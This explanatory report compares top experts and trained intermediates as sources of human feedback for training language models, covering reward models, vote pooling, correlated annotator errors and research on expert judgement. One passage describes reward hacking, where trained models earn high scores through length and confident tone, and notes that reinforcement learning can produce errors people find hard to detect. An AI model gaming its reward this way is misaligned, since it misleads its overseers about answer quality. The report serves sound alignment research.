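# Top experts or deliberate intermediates as sources of human feedback for AI alignment

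## The feedback, the people and the question

Human feedback is what people tell AI developers about a system's output, such as which of two answers is better and why. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it to train and check their models. They need it most when software can't check the answer. A program can verify a sum or run code, but a person has to judge whether an explanation is clear or advice is sound. The usual way to train on these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces answers, each answer gets a score derived from human judgements, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

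The people who give this feedback differ in skill. In this report, a top expert is among the best performers in a field, judged by test results where these exist and otherwise by long experience and standing. A deliberate intermediate has training in the field but is well below the top, and reaches judgements by explicit step-by-step reasoning. A crowdworker is a paid annotator with no special training in the field. On a common view of skill, top experts see the right answer immediately but struggle to explain why it is right, while intermediates reason in words but are slower and make more mistakes. If that view is right, a developer who wants both good judgements and good reasons may have to get them from different people.

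### One answer through the pipeline

Suppose a man who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot writes two drafts. Draft A is long and warm and tells him that the two drugs do not affect each other. Draft B is shorter and warns that ibuprofen can raise his blood pressure and, combined with lisinopril, strain his kidneys. It suggests paracetamol instead.

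A label is a bare verdict, either a score or a choice of the better of two answers, as when a doctor reads answers A and B and picks B. Labels often also record how strong the preference is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of some 40,000 comparisons that the chipmaker NVIDIA collected. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and could also reject both.

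The doctor might add, "B is better because it warns him about his kidneys." The reasons a person gives for a label are called a rationale. NVIDIA's annotators had to write a rationale of 10 to 50 words for each choice.

A critique is a written account of particular flaws in an answer. Here it could read, "Draft A is wrong that the drugs do not affect each other, since ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril." It needs no second draft for comparison, and an editor can use it to find the mistake. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3* that a low mark for factual correctness does not show where the mistake is in an answer of several thousand words. For this companion data set, people wrote two to ten sentences about a single answer, and a separate group then edited the answer to follow the critique.

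Their worked example shows that critiques can differ a lot even when labels barely do. A user had typed only "Tourism marriage", and the model replied with a long list of facts about destination weddings. One annotator called the reply perfectly helpful and two called it mostly helpful. Of those two, one named no fault. The other gave the only critique an editor could act on, objecting that some of the list was generic and singling out the point about "unique experiences" as unnecessary.

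The doctor could also write down what any good answer to this kind of question must contain: three points for the warning about blood pressure, three for the kidneys, two for a safer painkiller, and two for advice on when to see a doctor. Such a list of criteria, often with points attached, is a rubric. Unlike the other kinds of feedback, a rubric has to work on answers its author has never seen. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, a survey of automatic scoring, Gehrmann (2025) describes rubrics as a popular alternative to a single overall preference, but adds that they work only if the criteria are clearly defined. Research groups differ widely even in how they define "hallucination rate", a standard measure of how often models make things up.

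No doctor can read the millions of drafts that a model produces in training, so developers train a second model to stand in for the human judge. This reward model learns from the human judgements to score answers, and its scores then steer the training of the first model. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores dates from 1952 and carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In the notation of Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, slightly simplified, the reward model gives draft A a score r(A) and draft B a score r(B), and the probability that a person prefers B is

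$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(B) - r(A))}}$$

Each draft's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the scores. With equal scores, each draft has an even chance. If B leads by one point, the formula gives it a 73 percent chance of winning, and if it leads by two points, 88 percent. In training, the labels are already known, and the computer adjusts the reward model until its scores make those labels as probable as possible. Suppose the model at first puts draft A one point ahead because of its length. The doctor's actual choice, B, then has a probability of only 27 percent, so the training step raises B's score and lowers A's.

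The formula does not include the doctor's reason. If one person picks B because of the kidneys and another because it is shorter, the reward model learns exactly the same thing from both choices on this pair. Which reason was right becomes clear only over many other pairs, where the shorter answer is not the medically better one.

Some newer reward models write a critique of an answer before they score it. Wang and colleagues trained both these and conventional reward models on their data and measured how often each picked the better of two answers on two standard tests. The best critique-writing models scored 84.2 percent on one test and 75.1 percent on the other, compared with 82.4 and 73.7 percent for the best conventional models, but they used more than a hundred times as much computation per judgement. The gain is small, and part of it may come from the critique-writing models' different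 base model, which had already been trained to reason. Because the models wrote the critiques themselves, the result gives little guidance on how useful human critiques are.

Mistakes in the labels matter more than you would expect from their number, because training pushes the model toward whatever scores well. If the judges favor long and confident answers, the reward model learns to favor them too, and the trained model can then earn high scores with length and confidence alone. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gehrmann lists studies that found reward models favoring verbosity, a confident tone, and style over content.

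All this assumes that the judge can tell a good answer from a bad one. In many cases, according to Gehrmann, automatic scorers already outperform human raters without expertise, and there is evidence that reinforcement learning can produce errors that people find increasingly hard to detect. Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge well unaided. For instance, a second model might list possible flaws in an answer, or two models might argue opposite sides before a human judge. NVIDIA's annotators could search the internet but could not use language models. Scalable oversight deliberately gives judges help from such models, which changes the judge's job. A doctor who knows about ibuprofen can judge the two drafts without help. Given an AI's design for a new drug, the same doctor has to decide whether an objection to the design is sound, without knowing the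 answer beforehand. That requires skill at following and testing an argument, which does not necessarily increase with skill at the task.

### Where the silent master comes from

The picture of the fast, wordless expert owes much to two brothers at the University of California, Berkeley, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the applied mathematician Stuart Dreyfus. In a report for the US Air Force, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, argued that learners start from abstract rules and come to depend on remembered concrete cases, the reverse of the usual view that learning moves from the concrete to the abstract. They later renamed some of the stages. The version that became standard is the one that Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, sets out with chess among its examples:

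| Stage | How the person decides | In chess |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies rules to features that anyone can recognise | Adds up the value of the pieces and exchanges whenever the sum is favourable |
| Advanced beginner | Adds maxims about patterns learned from examples | Attacks a weakened king's side |
| Competent | Chooses a plan, then reasons about what matters to it | A good club player decides to go for the king and accepts losses elsewhere |
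| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, then works out what to do | A master sees that she should attack and calculates how |
| Expert | Sees at once what to do | A grandmaster plays well at five to ten seconds a move |

The deliberate intermediate best fits the competent stage, though on this account even a chess master still has to calculate. Dreyfus says that at the top stage, "normally an expert does not calculate". In his favourite demonstration, the international master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out to him at about one per second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This result, from one player in one series of games, suggests that quick judgement can work without spare attention, but it does not show whether Kaplan could have explained his moves afterwards.

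The brothers' most important claim for feedback is that experts follow no rules, and that asking for them makes experts fall back on the ones they learned in school. Dreyfus and Dreyfus use this in *From Socrates to Expert Systems* to explain why engineers in the 1970s and 1980s struggled to build "expert systems", programs that ran on rules collected from specialists. The specialists had trouble supplying the rules. For a developer, such a rationale would be worse than no rationale, because it would attach a beginner's reasons to an expert's label and the developer couldn't tell from the text that they didn't match. The brothers' example is a ballistics witness who has looked at thousands of bullets. A jury will not accept "I have seen many of these", so the witness talks about individual marks and the rules that connect them, which is not how he knows. Courts then come to favour witnesses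 who argue well over witnesses who judge well. The brothers give no data for this example, but a developer who selects annotators by the quality of their written reasons runs the same risk.

This theory is based on descriptions: interviews with pilots, flight manuals, a study of how chess players see the board, and one man's account of learning to improvise jazz. Its authors distrusted laboratory experiments, citing research in which judges set bail by the published guidelines when they knew they were in an experiment, but relied on the recommendations of lawyers and probation officers in court. The theory has long been used in professional training, and a review, *Skill progression models in emergency medicine training*, found it was the most cited framework in its area. Psychologists who study expertise have been more critical. *Expertise and intuition* (Gobet and Chassy, 2009) found empirical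 weaknesses both in this theory and in psychologist Herbert Simon's rival theory.

The sharpest dispute is about whether experts act without deliberating. Fernand Gobet, a psychologist who studies chess, objected that the theory ignored Adriaan de Groot's think-aloud studies, in which strong players spoke their thoughts while choosing a move. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, replied that he had overlooked a condition, since experts simply do what works "when things are proceeding normally" but may well stop to think when they are not. Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, answered that every one of de Groot's standard records shows players searching through possible moves, and that one of the three test positions was quite ordinary.

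Gobet seems to be right on the narrow point, but the two sides are closer than they sound, since a grandmaster can play well in five seconds and still search when given ten minutes. In a later restatement, *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) allow for deliberation when a case is new, or when the stakes are high and there is time, though they still hold that experts often cannot explain what they do. Someone who rates AI answers usually has minutes rather than seconds, and may meet answers unlike anything a human colleague would write. Even the expert Dreyfus describes would start to reason under those conditions, so whether experts can explain their ratings may depend a good deal on how the developer sets up the work. Controlled experiments test the theory more directly than either side's examples do.

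### Four things that "better feedback" can mean

Comparing the two groups' feedback means comparing their accuracy, ability to state reasons, agreement with peers and cost. A group can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Accuracy is how often a verdict matches the truth or, where nobody can check the truth, the verdict that well-informed people would reach after careful study. Its meaning is clear for answers about ibuprofen but much less clear for two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish, the example Lambert uses in his lecture. For such poems, a top expert's advantage may shrink to a difference in taste.

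Annotators who can state their reasons must both write them down and give the real ones. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the paper on an earlier NVIDIA data set, a language model sorted annotators' written justifications by topic. Only 5.9 percent mentioned style and 1.4 percent mentioned sycophantic factors such as similarity to the user's prompt, although earlier research had found that both sway human judgements substantially. The paper attributes this to its guidelines, which told annotators to attend to substance. But the annotators may equally have learned which reasons to write down, and their text alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

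Agreement is the easiest of the four to measure and the easiest to mistake for accuracy. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgements on each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely, so some of the agreement comes from the filter. Agreement was no higher on science questions, for which annotators needed a relevant degree (0.894), than on general ones (0.896), though the questions differed too. If skill varies within the group, this kind of filter can also discard correct judgements. When four people miss the problem with draft A and one pharmacologist sees it, the pharmacologist's judgement is the outlier. The NVIDIA team examined a sample of outliers in its critique data and judged that they tended to be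 mistaken. This is reassuring for that pool of annotators but may not hold for one with mixed skill.

Cost limits every other choice. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000 and says much of the first batches is wasted while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. Gehrmann calls it notoriously challenging to hire raters with the expertise to judge long texts. An hour of a top expert's time may cost as much as many hours of an intermediate's, so the fair comparison is often between one expert and several intermediates. Pay also affects effort. Wang and colleagues found that when NVIDIA's editors disagreed with the critiques they were supposed to apply, the critics were right much more often than the editors, probably because accepting a serious criticism meant more work for the editor.

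### Why the best group may differ by kind of feedback

For labels, the standard reward model uses only the verdict, so it doesn't matter if an expert gives no explanation. The case for top experts is strongest for this kind of feedback, though it depends on their price and on how well several cheaper judges do when a developer pools their votes.

A rationale's value as feedback depends on how well it reflects the reasoning behind the judgement. Intermediates who reason step by step produce the rationale on the way to the label, so it reflects how they reached the label, even if both are wrong more often than an expert's. One relevant line of research concerns the "paradox of expertise", the idea that people lose access to their own reasoning as they gain skill. Another concerns the intermediate effect, the finding that people of intermediate skill recall and explain more of a case than novices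 or experts do.

A critic can point out a flaw without knowing how he or she noticed it, which arguments about silent experts tend to overlook. Dreyfus and Dreyfus themselves observe that experts answered with examples when Socrates pressed them for a rule, and a critique is close to an example because it identifies a particular fault, such as a false sentence. Others can often check the fault once a critic has pointed it out. So a top expert who could never explain a general method might still write excellent critiques, provided the developer asks "what is wrong with this?" rather than "how do you decide?". Writing a rubric requires stating the general rules that the brothers thought experts had left behind, so if their theory is right, top experts should disappoint most at this task.

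There is less evidence on these points than the number of annotation studies suggests, because many of them compare experts with crowdworkers and leave out intermediates. The word "specialist" can also mislead. For its science and coding tasks, for instance, NVIDIA required an undergraduate degree in the subject or experience as a software engineer, and many people who meet that requirement are nowhere near the top of their field.

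## Statistical theory: what judges of different skill contribute

A developer who knows how often a judge is right and what the judge charges can estimate what that judge's labels are worth. Suppose a top expert picks the better of two answers 90 percent of the time, a deliberate intermediate does so 75 percent of the time, and five intermediate labels cost as much as one expert label. The better buy depends on how the developer uses the labels, and even more on whether the intermediates tend to make the same mistakes.

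### Five votes on one pair

Suppose five intermediates judge the same pair of answers and the developer goes with the majority. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one person makes a mistake by another no more likely. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

$$10(0.75)^3(0.25)^2 + 5(0.75)^4(0.25) + (0.75)^5 \approx 0.26 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 0.90$$

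So the five intermediates match the expert at the same price. A majority vote among three of them would be right 84 percent of the time, and among seven, 93 percent. The result goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a modern form, in which the majority's accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows, provided voters are independent, equally accurate and better than a coin toss.

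Equal accuracy matters here because weaker members can make a good group less accurate. In this example, a majority vote of the expert and two intermediates is right exactly 90 percent of the time, the same as the expert alone, but costs 40 percent more.

### One vote on each of five pairs

Training a reward model requires patterns that show up across thousands of pairs, not a reliable verdict on any particular pair, so the developer can give each intermediate a different pair to judge.

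Say that an answer with a warning about drug interactions really is better than an answer without one in 60 percent of pairs. Score a label +1 if the judge picks the answer with the warning and −1 otherwise. Perfect labels would average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A judge who is right with probability p flips a share 1 − p of them, which shrinks the average by a factor of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The expert's labels therefore average 0.16 and an intermediate's 0.10. The random scatter in an average of n labels is about 1/√n in both cases, so

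$$\left(\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{scatter}}\right)^2 \approx n\,(2p-1)^2 \times 0.2^2$$

Each label therefore contributes in proportion to (2p − 1)², which is 0.64 for the expert and 0.25 for an intermediate. Five intermediate labels contribute 1.25, about twice as much as the one expert label that costs the same. With 1,000 expert labels, the pattern is about 5 standard errors from zero, and with 5,000 intermediate labels it is about 7. Intermediates are the better buy if an expert label costs more than 0.64/0.25, or about 2.6, times as much as an intermediate label.

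Under the same rule, someone who is right 60 percent of the time produces labels worth 0.04 each, so it takes 16 of them to match one from the expert. The argument for many cheap labels therefore favors trained intermediates much more than people who are close to guessing.

Pooling votes is therefore also wasteful in training. Five votes on one pair produce a single label worth about 0.63, half of what the same votes are worth on five different pairs. Pooling makes more sense for a test set, because a developer checking a finished model needs the right verdict on each item.

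The rule is approximate. It holds best for weak patterns, and expert labels are worth relatively more where a pattern has few exceptions. It also assumes that a judge's mistakes are unrelated to the pattern the model is supposed to learn, the assumption most likely to fail.

### When the intermediates share a misconception

Suppose the intermediates all learned from the same outdated textbook. It misleads them on 15 percent of pairs, where each is right only 30 percent of the time. On the rest they are right 83 percent of the time, so their average is still 75 percent. A majority vote of five is now right on 96 percent of the ordinary pairs but only 16 percent of the misleading ones, or 84 percent overall. Adding more voters barely helps. Accuracy peaks just below 86 percent with eleven voters and then settles at 85 percent, because a very large group gets every ordinary pair right and every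 misleading pair wrong.

Sending every three-to-two split to the expert would correct only some of these errors. On more than half of the misleading pairs, at least four of the five intermediates agree on the wrong answer, so the expert never sees them. If the expert is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds of pair, this method raises overall accuracy to 89 percent. That is still slightly worse than having the expert judge everything, and it costs about 24 percent more.

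In training, the damage is worse than the 75 percent average suggests. On the misleading pairs, 2p − 1 is −0.4, so the labels train the reward model to prefer the wrong answer, and more labels reinforce the error. If the textbook denied that ibuprofen affects blood-pressure drugs, the model would learn to reward answers that leave out the warning. Experts can also learn misconceptions from teachers and textbooks, but the example assumes that the expert's errors are purely random. A developer who hires just one expert has no second opinion to expose such a misconception.

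According to the encyclopedia, people who vote by secret ballot and never talk to each other still make correlated errors when they share evidence, concepts and methods. Crowdworkers' labels are consistent with this. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes six data sets. In one, 164 workers decided whether one statement followed from another, with ten labels per item. The average worker was right 83.6 percent of the time. Ten independent judges of that accuracy would reach about 99 percent by majority vote, but the actual majority reached 89.3 percent. On a set of music clips, the majority was right 69.7 percent of the time, less than the average worker's 73.3 percent. Shared errors are probably not the whole explanation, because these averages count every worker equally, although a few gave far more labels than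 the others.

Researchers often express the loss as an effective number of judges. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then n judges are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The textbook misconception gives a correlation of 0.19, so the five intermediates are worth about 2.8. Recent measurements come mainly from panels of language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39, which made nine AI judges worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, where independence would predict almost none. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were worth 3.5, and using different model families or prompts did not get rid of the shared errors.

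Extra judges add nothing when their judgments are perfectly correlated. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) shows that the majority accuracy of three judges, each of accuracy p, falls from 3p² − 2p³ to p as their correlation rises from zero to one. The three language models in that study had a correlation of 0.96 in their stock-market calls. None of these panels included people, and intermediates with varied training may well do better. But a developer who recruits all of them from one course or firm has little reason to expect that.

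### What a near-perfect judge leaves out

So far each judge has had one fixed accuracy, but a real judge does better when one answer is much better than the other. To allow for this, researchers add a skill parameter β to the Bradley-Terry formula, which otherwise treats all judges alike:

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(B) - r(A))}}$$

A judge with a β of zero picks at random, and a judge with a higher β more reliably picks the answer with the higher true score. The expert's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and an intermediate's are 3 to 1. Since 9 is 3 squared, the expert's β is double the intermediate's if both odds come from pairs with the same gap in true score.

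Under the formula, a near-perfect judge's choices show which answer is better but almost nothing about how much better it is. Judges with a β of 1 pick the better answer 62 percent of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 88 percent of the time when it is 2, so their error rate shows how big the gap is. Judges with a β of 10 pick it 99.3 percent of the time at the smaller gap and almost 100 percent at the larger. The size of the gap matters because training trades one quality against another according to their scores.

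In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) built a method on this idea. For each question, their program picks the judge whose answer would most improve its estimate of the true scores. They tested it on simulated restaurant recommendations with 21 artificial judges, with β from 0 to 4. After 100 questions, it had learned the scores better than a program that always asked the most skilled judge. Their program started with high-β judges to learn which features were good or bad, then moved to lower-β ones to learn how much each feature mattered.

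This argument for intermediates is weaker than it first looks. The program was given every judge's β in advance, and the judges erred mostly on close calls, as the formula requires. Someone with a misconception can err even when the gap is wide, and the program would treat those errors as evidence about the gap's size. Skilled judges are also more informative than a single pair suggests. An expert who prefers an answer with a kidney warning to one with a friendly tone and tidy formatting has shown that the warning outweighs the other two combined. Developers can also ask judges to rate the size of the gap, as NVIDIA did with its six-point scale.

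Skill also varies by subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let each judge's β depend on the question, so that each of four simulated judges was reliable only in a specialty. They then trained simulated machines to balance a pole and to walk. The walker's final reward averaged 259 when the program picked judges at random and 890 when it always picked the judge with the highest β for the question. For the pole, the reward rose from 396 to 756, but the five runs varied so much that the size of that gain is uncertain.

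This seems to contradict Barnett and colleagues, who found that the most skilled judge was often not the best one to ask, but the difference probably comes from how the two programs interpreted answers. Barnett and colleagues' program adjusted for each judge's β. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's made no such adjustment, and its judges were close to guessing outside their specialties. A less skilled judge's mistakes are mostly noise unless the program accounts for that judge's skill, in which case they are useful. Ordinary reward-model training is closer to Daniels-Koch and Freedman's setup because it gives everyone the same β. Daniels-Koch and Freedman concede that with real people, nobody can look up who is most expert on a question.

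*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) takes price into account. Its program decides which judge to ask and whether another answer is worth the cost. In simulations, it learned the hidden scores more accurately when it could choose the judge than when it got one at random. The method has to keep track of every possible set of scores, which is feasible for three types of research paper but not for a language model. In the paper's one example with realistic prices, the "judges" were Covid tests, ranging from a $1.20 symptom survey to a $62 laboratory test.

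They also show how to estimate β from choices alone. But the formula contains β and the gap only as a product, so a judge who is right 90 percent of the time may be highly skilled or may have had easy pairs. To compare two judges, a developer has to give them the same pairs.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) presents the most general version of the argument, studying what a program can infer from behavior rather than from labels. In one simulation, a driver merges into traffic and the program must infer which of four sets of priorities the driver has. A far-sighted driver merges in much the same way whatever the priorities are, so the program learns almost nothing. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed swings off the road to overtake, which reveals that priority. The program learns about half of what there is to know about the short-sighted driver's priorities.

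But this worked only because the program had the right model of the driver's flaw. When Chan and colleagues had it treat systematic errors as random noise, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behavior. They also found that a roughly correct model was often good enough. So intermediates' mistakes are useful to a developer if someone knows what kind they are, and written reasons are one possible way to find out.

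### Estimating skill without an answer key

All of these methods need some idea of how accurate each judge is, and developers often have no answer key to check against. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the right answers and the judges' error rates together. It works like this:

1. Take a provisional answer for every item, usually the majority vote.
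2. Compare each judge's labels with the provisional answers, and count how often the judge said A when the answer was B and the reverse.
3. Work out each item's answer again, this time as a probability, with more weight on judges who made fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses the formula below, in the notation of *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), slightly simplified:

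$$P(\text{answer is } k \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_m \mid k)$$

Here π is the share of items whose right answer is k, and θ is how often judge m gives the label z when the right answer is k. Suppose A and B are equally common, the expert says B and two intermediates say A. A majority vote would choose A. The formula gives odds for B of 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1, a toss-up, because the expert's vote cancels the two intermediate votes. Two intermediates are still a poor substitute for the expert, because they often disagree, and then their votes cancel each other out.

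It may seem odd that error rates can come out of labels alone. The information is in the pattern of agreement. If errors are independent, the share of items on which two judges agree, minus the share on which they disagree, equals the product of their values of 2p − 1. The expert agrees with each intermediate on 70 percent of items, a difference of 0.40. Two intermediates agree with each other on 62.5 percent, a difference of 0.25. Three judges give three such equations, and solving for the expert gives

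$$(2p-1)^2 = \frac{0.40 \times 0.40}{0.25} = 0.64, \quad \text{so } p = 0.9$$

These estimates required no known right answers. But if the intermediates share the misconception from the textbook, they still agree with the expert 70 percent of the time and now also agree with each other 70 percent of the time, because they make the same mistakes. The same equations then put the expert's accuracy at 82 percent and the intermediates' at 81. If the misconception covers 20 percent of pairs instead of 15, with the same average accuracy, the method ranks the expert below the intermediates, at 80 percent against 84, because it counts their shared errors as evidence of skill and lowers the expert's estimate for disagreeing with them.

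A few items with known answers can prevent this. *VGGSounder* (2025), a set of video clips labeled for what people can see and hear in them, fixed the answers to a trusted subset and set the method to trust in-house experts from the first round. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started from 400 human-checked labels when combining the labels of two language models. Expensive experts may be most useful for labeling a few hundred items that show how far to trust everyone else. This only works if those items include the ones that mislead the intermediates.

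How much the method gains over a majority vote depends on the judges. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a gain of six to seven percentage points in simulations with independent votes, which shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 points without deliberately bad annotators. Gains on real labels are less consistent. Wullschleger and colleagues compared majority voting and the Dawid-Skene method with models that also estimate how difficult each item is. The difficulty models came first on four of the six data sets, but only by small margins. Dawid-Skene did well on photographs of similar-looking animals, which people confuse in predictable ways that the method can learn. The annotators were crowdworkers and other laypeople, so the results do not show how well the method would sort experts from intermediates.

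The method also conflicts with the earlier advice to give every judge different pairs, because it can only learn from items that several people have labeled. A sensible compromise is to have all judges label a small common set and give each judge different pairs for the remaining labels.

### When judges want different things

Every calculation so far assumes that each question has one right answer, which judges either give or fail to give. Freedman and colleagues make this assumption openly, and note that in three well-known RLHF projects annotators and researchers disagreed on 23 to 37 percent of comparisons. Some of that disagreement is error, but some comes from differences in what people want, which a higher β doesn't remove. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single model serves a mixed population best if it learns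 the average of the different groups' rewards, and that learning this average requires more information about the annotators than ordinary training uses.

The same annotator may also judge the same pair differently at different times. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in comparisons of robot movements, where annotators also apply different criteria. They argue that a single reward model averages these criteria even when they are incompatible, so they train a model with four scoring components instead. The parameter β can account for random inconsistency, but not for lasting differences in criteria.

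Judges are hard to rank by their labels alone. A lone expert among intermediates can look just like someone with unusual taste, since both keep disagreeing with the majority. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that estimates of ability may be biased against annotators who hold valid minority views. Researchers can tell experts from people with unusual taste by using questions with known answers, but only in fields that have such questions.

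## Track records: where experts judge better and where they do not

The calculations so far assumed that the top expert is right 90 percent of the time and each intermediate 75 percent. A gap like this exists in some professions, but in others researchers have looked for one and found almost none. In those professions, a developer who pays for an expert's reputation may get little for the money.

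### Two conditions for trusting an expert

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's experiments showed intuitive judgement going wrong, while his colleague in the field Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition works. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, which are things a person can notice that have a stable link to what happens next. The person must also have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

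A burning building probably gives early signs that it will collapse, and a fire commander soon finds out whether he read them correctly. A stock trader has no comparable signs to learn from, because if public information predicted a price rise, the price would already have risen. People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

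The feedback condition is harder to meet than it looks. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015) that managers learn how the people they hired turned out but not how the people they rejected would have done. Annotators usually get even less feedback, because nobody tells them later whether the draft they preferred was better, so their skill has to come from outside the annotation work.

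Larrick and Feiler stress that people learn from what others have recorded as well as from their own experience, and this matters for intermediates. A doctor would need many patients and careful records to discover alone that ibuprofen can strain the kidneys of people on lisinopril, but a medical student can read it in a minute. Where the knowledge comes from published studies, long experience may add little.

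In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed which professions show expertise. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, he found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, mathematicians, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Performance was better where outcomes were predictable and feedback was good, and it also helped if the thing being judged did not change.

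Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule, which makes a job title a poor guide to who should label what. Shanteau's own list has a likely counterexample in intelligence analysts. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* examined 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports, 2,013 of which used phrases like "likely" that the researchers could turn into numbers. It found that these 2,013 forecasts were very well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the wording implied, and if anything too cautious.

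Few of these studies compare experts with intermediates, but Larrick and Feiler describe early studies in which practicing clinical psychologists diagnosed no better than psychology students. The psychologists had years of practice but were not necessarily the best in their field.

Confidence does not help much in identifying good judges. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as sure of them. He and Klein explain that confidence depends on how well the information hangs together, so weak but consistent evidence can make a judge very confident. Weather forecasters are an exception. Larrick and Feiler report that when forecasters give a 90 percent chance of rain, it rains 90 percent of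 the time, and they find out every day whether they were right. A developer who weights votes by annotators' stated confidence therefore needs annotators whose confidence has been tested.

Experienced judges are also inconsistent. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians decide from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments and applied it to new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it applied the clinician's policy consistently. A reward model can improve on its annotators in the same way, as long as their errors are mostly random and don't come from a shared misconception.

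### Political experts and their predictions

The largest test of established experts is psychologist Philip Tetlock's, published in 2005. It ran for almost 20 years and, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. For a typical question, the expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes of the next election: the government would lose power, keep it or strengthen its position (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). Most of the experts had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years in their field.

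Tetlock's experts barely beat a strategy of giving every outcome a one-in-three chance, and they did worse than a simple rule that the recent past would continue. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock says that events they were 90 percent sure of happened about 70 percent of the time. But the experts clearly beat Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts Collins calls "truly woeful", a result that popular accounts tend to leave out. Extra experience made no difference to the experts' accuracy, and neither did forecasting within their own specialty.

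So some knowledge helped a lot, but additional knowledge hardly helped. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock say the benefit levels off at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper. Beyond that, they say, doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes add close to nothing. This is about the best evidence there is for replacing famous experts with well-trained intermediates.

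The economist Bryan Caplan objected, however, as Collins reports, that the study's questions were hard and the answers restricted to plausible ones, so experts could not show their advantage by rejecting silly answers. That objection matters more for AI feedback than for politics, since chatbots do produce silly answers that look fine to an outsider. Tetlock and colleagues also concede that the study did not try to get the experts' best work. The experts answered anonymously and had nothing at stake. Experts' advantage also varies by topic. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyzed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders.

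The experts' style of thinking mattered more to their forecasts than their credentials did. Tetlock borrowed the terms "hedgehogs" for people who apply one big idea everywhere and "foxes" for people who piece together many small ones. Foxes forecast better, and they were more likely to say "however", while hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover". Collins reports that when events surprised them, foxes shifted their beliefs by 59 percent of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19 percent.

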